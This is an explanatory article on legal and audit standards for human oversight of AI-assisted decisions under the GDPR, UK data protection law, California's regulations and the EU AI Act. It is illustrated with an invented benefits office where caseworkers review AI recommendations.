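# Minimum Standards for Human Oversight of AI Decisions: What Conformance Requires and What Counts as Non-Conformance

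## What is a minimum control standard for AI decisions?

A minimum control standard for AI-mediated decisions sets out the minimum conditions that the people, the system and the organisation must meet before anyone may rely on an AI output to make a decision that matters to someone. A decision is AI-mediated if an AI system makes it alone or a person makes it based on the system's output. Examples include credit scoring, sifting job applications and awarding welfare benefits. Organisations that use AI for such work often promise that a human checks it, and a minimum standard specifies what that check must involve. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' own handling of personal data, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human does not by itself produce better outcomes and should not become a way to deflect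 accountability for the system's decisions.

No single minimum control standard for AI decisions applies worldwide. The requirements are spread across the EU AI Act and the draft technical standards meant to fill in its detail, data protection law (above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR), US federal rules, and rulings by courts and regulators. Some of these sources are unfinished. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), issued its guideline on human oversight as a stopgap while the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was in development.

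### The benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week. An AI system reads each claim and recommends granting or refusing it. 5% of its recommendations are wrong, either because they would pay people who do not qualify or because they would turn away people who do. A caseworker signs each recommendation before it becomes a decision, and may override it, which means replacing it with their own decision. The caseworker is the overseer, the company that sold the system is its provider, and the office is its deployer.

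Three quantities describe how this arrangement performs. The error rate, *e*, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, here 5%, or 50 recommendations a week. The catch rate, *h*, is the share of those wrong outputs that the caseworker detects and corrects. An error does not count as caught if the caseworker doubts the claim but signs anyway. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of the 950 correct outputs a week that the caseworker wrongly changes. Neither *h* nor *f* means much alone, because a caseworker who reversed every recommendation would catch every error but also make every correct result wrong.

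### Controls and minimums

A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a specified kind of failure. Auditors tie each control to an objective. The AICPA (2019), the American accountants' professional body, defines this objective as the control's aim or purpose and links it to the risk that the control should reduce. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also pairs controls with risks in its guidance *Human review*. It lists meaningful review of AI decisions as a "control measure" alongside the risk that nobody carries out the review or that reviewers do it badly.

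The Gradient Institute's *De-Risking Automated Decisions* sorts measures for automated decisions into preventative, detective and corrective ones, and the benefits office could use all three. It could prevent some errors by programming the system to withhold a recommendation and alert a caseworker when a claimant's income records conflict with the declared income. It could detect others by re-deciding a sample of signed claims each month, and correct a wrongful refusal by reopening the claim and paying the arrears. The caseworker's sign-off is harder to classify because it detects and corrects a faulty recommendation, and so prevents a faulty decision.

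An organisation that misses a minimum standard is not allowed to continue the activity, while one that ignores good practice can continue but may do worse than its peers. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published twelve practices for consultation in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It described them as a "menu" and said it did not intend to set an international standard. In *Response to Consultation* (2026), the governance adviser Shankar Siva asked for "a threshold, not a ceiling", objecting that a bank could adopt all twelve on paper and still be unable to show that its governance had worked for any particular decision.

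The FSB offers a menu of options because its decisions are not binding and it expects more of large, complex and highly connected institutions than of small ones. Siva replies that proportionality governs how much an institution should do above some minimum, so there has to be a minimum. Siva is promoting a framework built on that idea, but the point holds without the framework. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) offers a five-level maturity scale for the supervision of AI, running from teams that define no risks to teams that document and monitor all the appropriate ones. An auditor can place a company on that scale, but someone still has to set the minimum by deciding which level is too low for the system to run.

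### The parts of a standard

A usable minimum has six parts.

| Part | What it settles | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which decisions and systems fall under it | Every AI recommendation to grant or refuse a claim |
| Requirement | What must be true | A caseworker with the full file and the authority to override assesses each claim |
| Evidence | What the office must produce to show this | Results from seeded errors: known wrong recommendations placed among real claims |
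| Pass mark | How good the evidence must be | A lowest acceptable *h* and a highest acceptable *f* |
| Verdict | Who compares evidence with pass mark, and in what terms | An auditor finds conformance or non-conformance |
| Consequence | What follows from the verdict | After a failure, the office stops relying on the recommendations until it passes a retest |

There are many written requirements for human oversight, but far fewer set a pass mark. The ICO's control measure applies "where appropriate" and calls for reviewers with "appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence", which leaves both the scope and the pass mark to judgement. A more precise standard is hard to write because, as Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough", and the effect of oversight depends on the technology, the individual and the setting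 together. A benefits claim tends to have a right answer under the rules, but when a task involves discretion, the EDPS points out that the overseer first needs criteria for what a good decision is. The EDPS nonetheless sees an urgent need for standardised frameworks and metrics, without which oversight risks becoming a formality.

Evidence of human oversight can be weak or strong. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklist items, such as whether a stop button exists, with studies that measure whether overseers notice bad outputs and override them accurately.

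Conformance means fulfilling a stated requirement, and non-conformance means failing to fulfil one, whether or not anyone is harmed. The wording for conformance comes from ISO 9000:2015, the international vocabulary for quality management, and the EU's railway agency reproduces it in its glossary entry *Conformity*. ISO's preferred English word is "conformity", with "conformance" as a deprecated synonym. "Compliance" is best kept for obeying the law. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has since replaced the 2015 edition and changed some of its definitions.

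A control can fail without causing harm, so the verdict does not depend on whether harm occurred. If the caseworkers sign 1,000 recommendations unread and all of them happen to be right, the office has still failed a requirement to assess each claim. Financial auditors apply the same reasoning. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing companies' controls over their financial reporting, the severity of a deficiency depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement and on how large the misstatement could be, not on whether one has occurred.

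Auditors may also grade the failure, and the grade determines the consequence. In *Conformity*, the Swiss certification body SQS treats a non-conformance as major if it compromises an organisation's ability to achieve the intended results, or raises serious doubt that its processes, products or services meet the requirements. The organisation must remedy a major non-conformance within three months, while a minor one can wait until the next audit. For AI systems, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists heavier measures at the level of regulatory compliance, including compulsory re-certification and the withdrawal of approval.

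### Approving, monitoring, reviewing

Humans usually approve each decision an AI system makes ("in the loop"), monitor the system and step in when needed ("on the loop"), or review decisions afterwards ("after the loop"). The loop metaphor has caused much confusion, and Baum and Laux replace it with the causal question of whether the system would produce a decision if the human did nothing.

In the benefits office, no claimant gets a decision without a caseworker's signature. The caseworker is therefore what Baum and Laux call a "gate", and they count any mandatory sign-off as in the loop, however routine it has become. If the office changed its software so that each recommendation took effect at five o'clock unless a caseworker had stopped it, the screen might look almost the same, but the caseworker would now be a "switch", who can block or change a decision but isn't needed for it to take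 effect.

Review happens afterwards if the decision has already taken effect, however short the delay. If the office held the week's decisions for a check on Friday, the check could still stop a wrong refusal. Once the letters have gone out, a reviewer can only reopen individual claims and improve the handling of later ones. High-volume offices often review a sample, and the EDPS warns that the harm may already have happened and that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed, especially if the system performs worse for some groups than for others. Manheim and Homewood accept later correction where an organisation can reverse the error cheaply enough, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent transaction. A wrongly refused benefit only partly fits that description, because back-payment restores the money but can't undo the weeks the claimant spent without it.

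In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* describes a human "in command" as someone who has high-level control over the whole system, including the choice of whether to use it, but does not necessarily follow particular cases.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest of these arrangements, but adds that it degrades into rubber-stamping as throughput rises. Rubber-stamping means approving AI outputs without an assessment that could have changed the result. Baum and Laux argue that a person who does this is in the loop but is not an overseer, while someone on the loop who is well prepared and able to intervene may protect people better. Their argument rests on definitions rather than measured performance, but it identifies a real difficulty in the benefits office. The caseworker runs the process and is also supposed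 to check it, and familiarity with the work can erode the detachment that checking needs. Where one person must do both, Baum and Laux suggest having an independent overseer at a higher level look at patterns across cases, or designing the software to show where the operator's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

### Oversight and control

Laws and guidance use "oversight" and "control" almost interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood separate them by timing and level. In their scheme, control happens before or during operation, is part of running the system, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and works through detection, remedy and incentives to do better. They call the two together "supervision". Oversight can prevent failures only by acting through a control. For example, a manager who discovers that the benefits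 system misreads self-employed income prevents no further errors until someone changes the system or takes those claims away from it.

Control needs either limits set in advance or a human who can judge quickly enough, so it fails when harm arrives faster than a person can understand and react. Oversight after the event depends on people detecting failures and being able to undo them or reduce their effects.

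The line between control and oversight is less clear than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood use "active oversight" to mean a person monitoring in real time, which is close to control. They also concede that the label can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. In their example, a factory line with a human quality inspector can be described as an automated line under oversight or as a single system with a human in the loop. Similarly, the caseworker's signature is oversight of the recommendation and part of the control over the decision. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management, but they don't accept merely pointing to a human in the loop as justification. Management must document the method, the risk it addresses, the conditions under which it is feasible, the ways it can fail and the plan for reviewing it.

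Manheim and Homewood also use "control" more narrowly than auditors do. They count a monthly re-check of signed claims as oversight, while an auditor counts it as a detective control. In the phrase "minimum control standard", "control" has the auditors' wider meaning.

### Design and operation

Auditors assess a control's design effectiveness and operating effectiveness separately, and AS 2201 defines both. Design effectiveness is whether the control would achieve its objective if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether the control is running as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence.

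A control can fail in its design or in its operation. If the caseworker's screen shows the recommendation but hides the claim file, the design has failed, because even a diligent caseworker cannot check the recommendation against the file. If the file is available and the procedure requires caseworkers to read it, but they sign in batches to clear a backlog, the operation has failed, though the design may be sound. These failures need different remedies, since extra staff would not be able to see the hidden file either, and new software would do little to reduce the backlog.

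Tests of design and tests of operation also use different evidence. To test design, auditors talk to staff, watch the work and inspect documents. To test operation, they may also re-perform the control, which in the benefits office would mean taking signed claims and repeating the caseworker's check from the file. AS 2201 ranks these methods by how much they ordinarily prove, from inquiry (the least) through observation and inspection to re-performance (the most). Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. By that ranking, a manager's assurance that "our caseworkers review every case" is the weakest evidence. A log of signatures is better, but it proves only that someone signed. The amount of evidence should grow with the risk, though a control can count as effective despite some deviations.

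Actual cases tend to mix failures of design and operation. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Client advisers had the authority to override its classifications, but the EDPS recounts that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. It adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The missing guidelines were a design failure, while the managers' prohibition was an operational failure that an auditor who read only the formal rules would have missed.

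## Which decisions are covered, and does adding a human take them out?

Laws differ on whether adding a human reviewer takes a decision out of their scope. Data protection law in the EU and the UK has special rules for automated decisions, as do California's privacy regulations, and those rules stop applying once a person is sufficiently involved. The EU AI Act covers systems according to their purpose, so human involvement does not take a system out of its scope, and anyone who uses a covered system must assign a competent person to oversee it. A caseworker who reviews an AI system's decisions at a benefits office could therefore exempt the office from the EU's special rules for automated decisions while helping it comply with the AI Act.

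### The EU's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

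Regulators decided early that a human signature alone does not take a decision outside the article, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result does not count. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) recounts that by 2019 the UK regulator was giving the same advice and treating a rubber-stamped decision as solely automated.

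A human reviewer may also come in after the decision has in effect been made. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA would not give details and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled (case C-634/21) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

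The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had only calculated a number, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. Baum and Laux treat the legal status of a score as a question of interpretation, which causal analysis can help frame but cannot settle.

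The Court set no threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement between human and machine can't serve as one. In the benefits office, where 5% of recommendations are wrong, a caseworker who read every file and never made a mistake would still agree with 950 of 1,000 recommendations, while one who read nothing would agree with all 1,000. To tell reliance from independent agreement, a court would need to know what the caseworker does when the recommendation is wrong.

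### Has the EU changed Article 22?

The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025, but the EU had not changed it by late October 2026. The proposal, part of a package of amendments to EU digital laws called the Digital Omnibus, would turn the prohibition into a conditional permission, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change. The proposal would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could make the same decision.

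The member states' governments seem unwilling to go that far. They negotiate in the Council of the EU, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text there appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026), lists several GDPR amendments, none of them to Article 22. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only after Parliament settles its own position, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 is still in use, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects it to an €825 million fine for Uber.

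### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has already replaced the prohibition in Article 22 of its GDPR. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D have allowed organisations to take most significant decisions by solely automated means, provided that they tell people about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The new articles do not apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

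The new text, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, keeps two restrictions. The organisation cannot use specially protected data, such as health records, for a solely automated decision unless the person explicitly consents, or unless a contract or law provides the ground and there is also a substantial public interest. It also cannot rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose Parliament has approved in advance.

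Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The article does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Article 22D allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to declare that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore lower the standard for a category of decisions without passing a new Act.

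The ICO set out its interpretation in draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five criteria for the reviewer, who is expected to apply them to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The reviewer must act before the decision takes effect and while it can still change. Entering the data does not count as human involvement, and neither does designing the system, which happens long before any particular case. The organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

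In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee's lateness and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning, so the manager is meaningfully involved. In another, a bank's system sets credit limits and a human looks at a case only after the customer complains, which means there is no meaningful human involvement in the decision. The ICO's third example is a system that only applies a simple rule that a human has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The provisions don't cover it because the system makes no decision of its own.

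The test is harder to meet when an organisation chains several AI systems together. In October 2026 the regulator set out its expectations for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that organisations must assess the whole workflow, and that a person who steps in at only one stage may not count as meaningfully involved. For example, a caseworker who approves the income figure at the start of a claim may have little influence over a refusal that comes after three more automated steps.

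The guidance was still a draft in November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO said it would publish the final version in winter 2026. DCMS, the responsible government department, announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. The Commission still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November. A statutory code of practice will follow. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026), the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027, but courts will have to take it into account.

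### California's test and how the three compare

California's privacy regulations, finalised in September 2025, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

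A business that does not meet this test when making a significant decision about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare must give people notice before using the technology, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

| Element | EU guidelines on Article 22 | UK draft guidance | California regulations |
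|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Competence to change the decision | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knowing how to interpret and use the output |
| Material | All the relevant data | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
| Authority | Authority to change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision |
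| Influence | Actual influence on the result | Ability to influence the outcome, and a review timed to have an actual impact on it | No separate requirement |

The UK draft requires reviewers to know the most about the system. A caseworker who knows that a score of 80 means "probably eligible" could satisfy California's first element without knowing that the system misreads self-employed income, but the UK draft would require them to understand that limitation. An earlier draft of California's regulations would have come closer to SCHUFA by covering technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but California removed that provision from the final version.

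The three tests specify the conditions under which a person reviews a decision, but not what share of errors the person must catch.

### The AI Act's high-risk class

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Annex III covers uses in recruitment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. It explicitly lists systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits.

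The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk class on 19 May 2026. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, quotes the guidelines as stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and a human reviewer doesn't change that intention.

A provider can still take a system with an Annex III purpose out of the high-risk class under Article 6(3), but only if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, do preparatory work for an assessment, or detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions. In the last case, it must not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The Commission reads all four conditions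 narrowly. The type of human involvement can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot gain the exemption merely by requiring human involvement.

In the draft's recruitment examples, a system that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications may count as procedural, but one that works out the necessary qualifications itself does not. Tools that extract information from CVs can qualify for the exemption, while tools that rank candidates are high-risk. A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions.

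A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must write down which condition applies and why, explain why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. The provider of a high-risk system has heavier duties: it must manage the system's risks, document it and declare that it conforms. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, a duty tied to the design requirements in Article 14. A deployer that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can become a provider, so a benefits office that set up an ordinary chatbot to recommend refusing claims could take on both sets of duties.

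Most of these obligations do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives businesses time to work with the technical standards and guidelines, which are still unfinished.

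### Taking part without overseeing

Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 and the AI Act require different things of the human. Many readers take Article 22 to require a "gate", a person whose contribution is necessary for the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who is prepared and able to intervene effectively. A caseworker who signs recommendations without reading them is a gate but isn't prepared to intervene effectively. A supervisor who watches a system closely and rightly leaves it alone contributes nothing to the individual result, but would have stopped a bad one.

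A person's position in the process also doesn't show whether they formed their own judgement. Baum and Laux contrast a radiologist, who examines a mammogram and the patient's history alongside the AI's findings, with a surgeon who sees the tissue beneath the surface only through a digital overlay. The radiologist has independent grounds to disagree with the AI, while the surgeon's judgement depends partly on the picture the machine provides. If the benefits office replaced the claim file with an AI-written summary, its caseworkers would become more like the surgeon. They would still sign every decision, but an error in the summary would affect their judgement without their noticing.

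Baum and Laux's argument explains why "a human approves every decision" is a poor answer under either law, though they do not offer it as an interpretation of the AI Act's terms. The regulators' tests for Article 22 already require more than approval, because the reviewer must have knowledge and authority and make a real assessment. The UK draft may not even require approval. A caseworker who reads each claim and can stop the recommendation before it takes effect could meet all five criteria, even though the recommendation would take effect without their approval.

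### Does the exemption reward nominal reviewers?

An organisation can escape the rules on automated decisions by persuading itself that its reviewers are meaningfully involved, and a nominal reviewer is much cheaper than a real one. If reading a benefits claim properly takes fifteen minutes, 1,000 claims a week would need 250 hours of work, or about seven full-time caseworkers. One person could sign 1,000 unread recommendations in a morning. Under the UK rules, an office that admits to automating its decisions must offer each claimant a human review, but an office with a nominal reviewer may tell claimants that a human has already reviewed their case.

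A decision with only a nominal reviewer is still legally a solely automated one, so an organisation that has ignored the safeguards is breaking the law. Under SCHUFA, even having a separate organisation make the final decision may not be enough to avoid the rules. The UK reform has also reduced the incentive to pretend that a human reviews decisions, because an organisation without a real reviewer can usually automate lawfully if it provides the four safeguards.

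That reply works only if someone checks, because organisations initially classify their own systems. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that many systems retain some human involvement. But in a report on recruitment published the same day, the ICO found that employers often used such labels when no human was meaningfully involved (Inside Privacy, 2026). The impact assessment also cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. These are organisations' own assurances, which auditors rank as the weakest kind of evidence. People affected by the decisions are badly placed to correct these assurances, since someone who believes a human refused their claim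 has little reason to invoke rules on automated decisions.

The objection is therefore right about the incentive, but wrong if it means that the law accepts nominal reviewers. Even genuine review leaves a weakness, because once the reviewer passes the test, human involvement replaces the other safeguards, however well or badly the reviewer performs. Suppose the caseworkers are trained, have full authority and read every file, but catch only 40% of the errors. They would correct 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations each week and let 30 through. The people affected by those 30 would have no right under Articles 22A to 22D to contest the decision, although welfare law may let them appeal.

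The AI Act requires human oversight in addition to other safeguards, so appointing an overseer does not release the provider from managing risks or the deployer from informing people about the system. An organisation can still appoint a nominal overseer to save money, but it gains no exemption. The Act is weaker where a provider claims an exemption under Article 6(3), because the provider again makes the first assessment itself. It must, however, justify that assessment in writing and register the system, and an authority can examine both.

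### The benefits office under both laws

Granting or refusing a benefit has a legal effect, so the office's decisions are significant ones under data protection law. Whether they are solely automated depends on what the caseworkers do. Applying the UK draft's criteria gives these results:

| What the caseworker does | Is the decision solely automated? |
|---|---|
| Assesses each claim from the full file, with training and authority to override | No |
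| Signs in batches without reading | Yes |
| Reads 100 of the 1,000 claims and signs the rest | Yes, for the other 900 |
| Can stop a recommendation until five o'clock | Yes, for any claim the caseworker has not assessed by then |
| Reopens claims after the letters have gone out | Yes |

An office in the EU would probably get the same answers under Article 22, but the consequences would be more severe. If its caseworkers sign without reading, it is taking decisions that the article generally prohibits. A public authority can rarely rely on a contract, and consent is doubtful when the claimant needs the money, so the office would need a law that authorises automated decisions and protects claimants. A UK office could carry on if it introduced the four safeguards, unless the claims involved health data, as disability claims do. It would then need either the claimant's explicit consent or both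 a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the automated decision. California's regulations govern businesses, so they would not apply to a public office.

If an EU office puts its system into service after 2 December 2027, the AI Act classifies the system as high-risk in every row of the table, because it recommends whether people should receive public benefits. This holds even if seven caseworkers read every file or the office calls the output "advice". A separate tool that only sorted scanned documents into folders might avoid that classification as procedural, provided that it did not profile claimants.

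## What must the overseer be able to do?

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, under Article 14, and the deployer, under Article 26.

### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, opens with a general requirement that providers design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

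Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the intended use and in any misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most for the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider that knows its system misreads self-employed income should therefore try to fix the system before relying on caseworkers to catch the errors. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) similarly warns against using oversight as a permanent workaround for an unsuitable system.

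Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could program the benefits system to refuse a signature until the caseworker has opened the claim file. It could also state in the instructions that nobody should review more than thirty claims a day, which would work only if the office's managers kept to the limit.

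Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| The overseer can | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation | The caseworker knows about the problem with self-employed income and would notice if refusals suddenly doubled |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated output | The caseworker knows that after a long run of correct recommendations it is tempting to sign the next one unread |
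| Interpret the output correctly | The caseworker knows whether a score of 80 is a probability or a ranking |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The caseworker can decide a claim from the file alone |
| Intervene in the system or bring it to a safe stop | The caseworker can halt the recommendations without losing half-processed claims |

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls this list a loose collection with little consistent structure. It includes a specific piece of equipment, the stop button, alongside "understanding limitations", which could mean many things. It also covers the system's output but not its input, although a caseworker who cannot see which payslip the system read may be unable to tell that the system misread it. Providers need not implement all five items in full for every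 system, because the list applies "as appropriate and proportionate". This flexibility leaves them unsure what they must do.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that paragraph 4 presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over AI agents in practice. If an agent at the benefits office could check bank records, write to an employer and send a refusal within seconds, a caseworker would rarely reach the stop button in time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes anticipatory oversight, in which people set limits before the agent acts. It argues that Article 14 already obliges providers to design for this as well if reacting to the agent's behaviour is not effective enough by itself.

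### Two people for biometric matches

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. The deployer must not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under *Recital 73* of the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of them can be the person operating the system, and automatic log entries may be enough to record the two checks.

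A second check is worth much more if it is independent of the first. Suppose each person would catch 60% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will miss 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4). If the second person follows the first, the pair will miss 40%, the same as one person alone. A log entry records that two people confirmed the match but may not record whether the first influenced the second. *Keeping an Eye on AI* found a related problem when it applied its template for documenting oversight to a hiring system. The system had two formally appointed overseers, and there was a risk that responsibility would be spread so thinly between them that neither acted on it.

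The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second check where people most need it. Paragraph 5 does not cover benefits claims, so one caseworker per claim is enough.

### What the deployer must add

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

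*Regulating AI Agents* reads these duties narrowly. It argues that the only explicit oversight duty is to appoint competent people, and that the duty to monitor requires only passive observation and suspension when a risk arises. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. An office that gave each caseworker 200 claims a day might rely on that freedom. A claimant's lawyer could answer that "necessary support" means little without enough time to read the file.

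DLA Piper points out that the deployer controls many of the conditions that make oversight work. It decides how long reviewers have, how managers measure productivity and what happens when a reviewer disagrees with the system. The legal scholar Melanie Fink groups the EU AI Act's requirements under the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system and their working environment. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports her warning that civil servants who are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions, but lack the understanding or time to influence them, are being set up for failure.

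### Four conditions for effective oversight

The Act does not define "effective". Sterz and colleagues define it by the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. On their definition, an overseer is effective only if they can do this reliably, which requires all four of these conditions: an action that would avert the risk is available, and the overseer knows about that action, is able to carry it out and wants to.

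Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The caseworker would lack it if the software accepted an override during the day but restored the original recommendation overnight. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options" because they only seem to have an effect.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a remedy. Suppose the system has counted a claimant's business turnover as personal income, and the caseworker's screen shows only the resulting refusal. The caseworker has full power to override the refusal but cannot see the error that would justify doing so. Overseers need only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of their role.

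Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion or tedium can weaken it, as when a caseworker who has signed 150 similar claims stops taking in what is on the screen. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight is ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person cannot help losing attention. On that view, the design of the job is at least as much at fault as the caseworker.

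An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other interests. A caseworker might notice a wrongful refusal and sign it anyway because the office pays a bonus for each claim cleared. An office can also discourage overrides by accident, for example by requiring caseworkers to write a report only when they disagree with the system. Some will then let errors through to avoid the paperwork.

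Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A caseworker whose overrides disappear overnight is therefore not morally responsible for the resulting refusals, even if their signature is on the letters. The office cannot reasonably blame them for errors it gave them no power to correct.

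Most of the conditions have a counterpart in the Act. The abilities to override and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the abilities to understand the system and interpret its output correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, because the law regulates what people do, not why. The threat of fines gives organisations a reason to comply, but it doesn't necessarily give caseworkers one. An office could therefore give its caseworkers all five abilities in Article 14 and still pay them to ignore errors.

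The definition is more useful for diagnosing why oversight fails than for deciding whether it is good enough. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how effective oversight must be in a given setting.

### From noticing an error to correcting it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes oversight as a cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. For the self-employed claimant, monitoring succeeds only if the caseworker can see the tax return, notices the turnover figure and realises what the system has done with it. The caseworker then assesses the risk, including whether other self-employed claimants face the same error. They may decide to override the recommendation, refer the problem to someone else or leave the result alone.

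To intervene, the caseworker needs authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention must be feasible at that moment. An override corrects only one claim, so if the system misreads every self-employed claimant's income, the caseworker also has to alert someone who can change the system or suspend its use for those claims. The overseers then resume monitoring and check whether the change worked.

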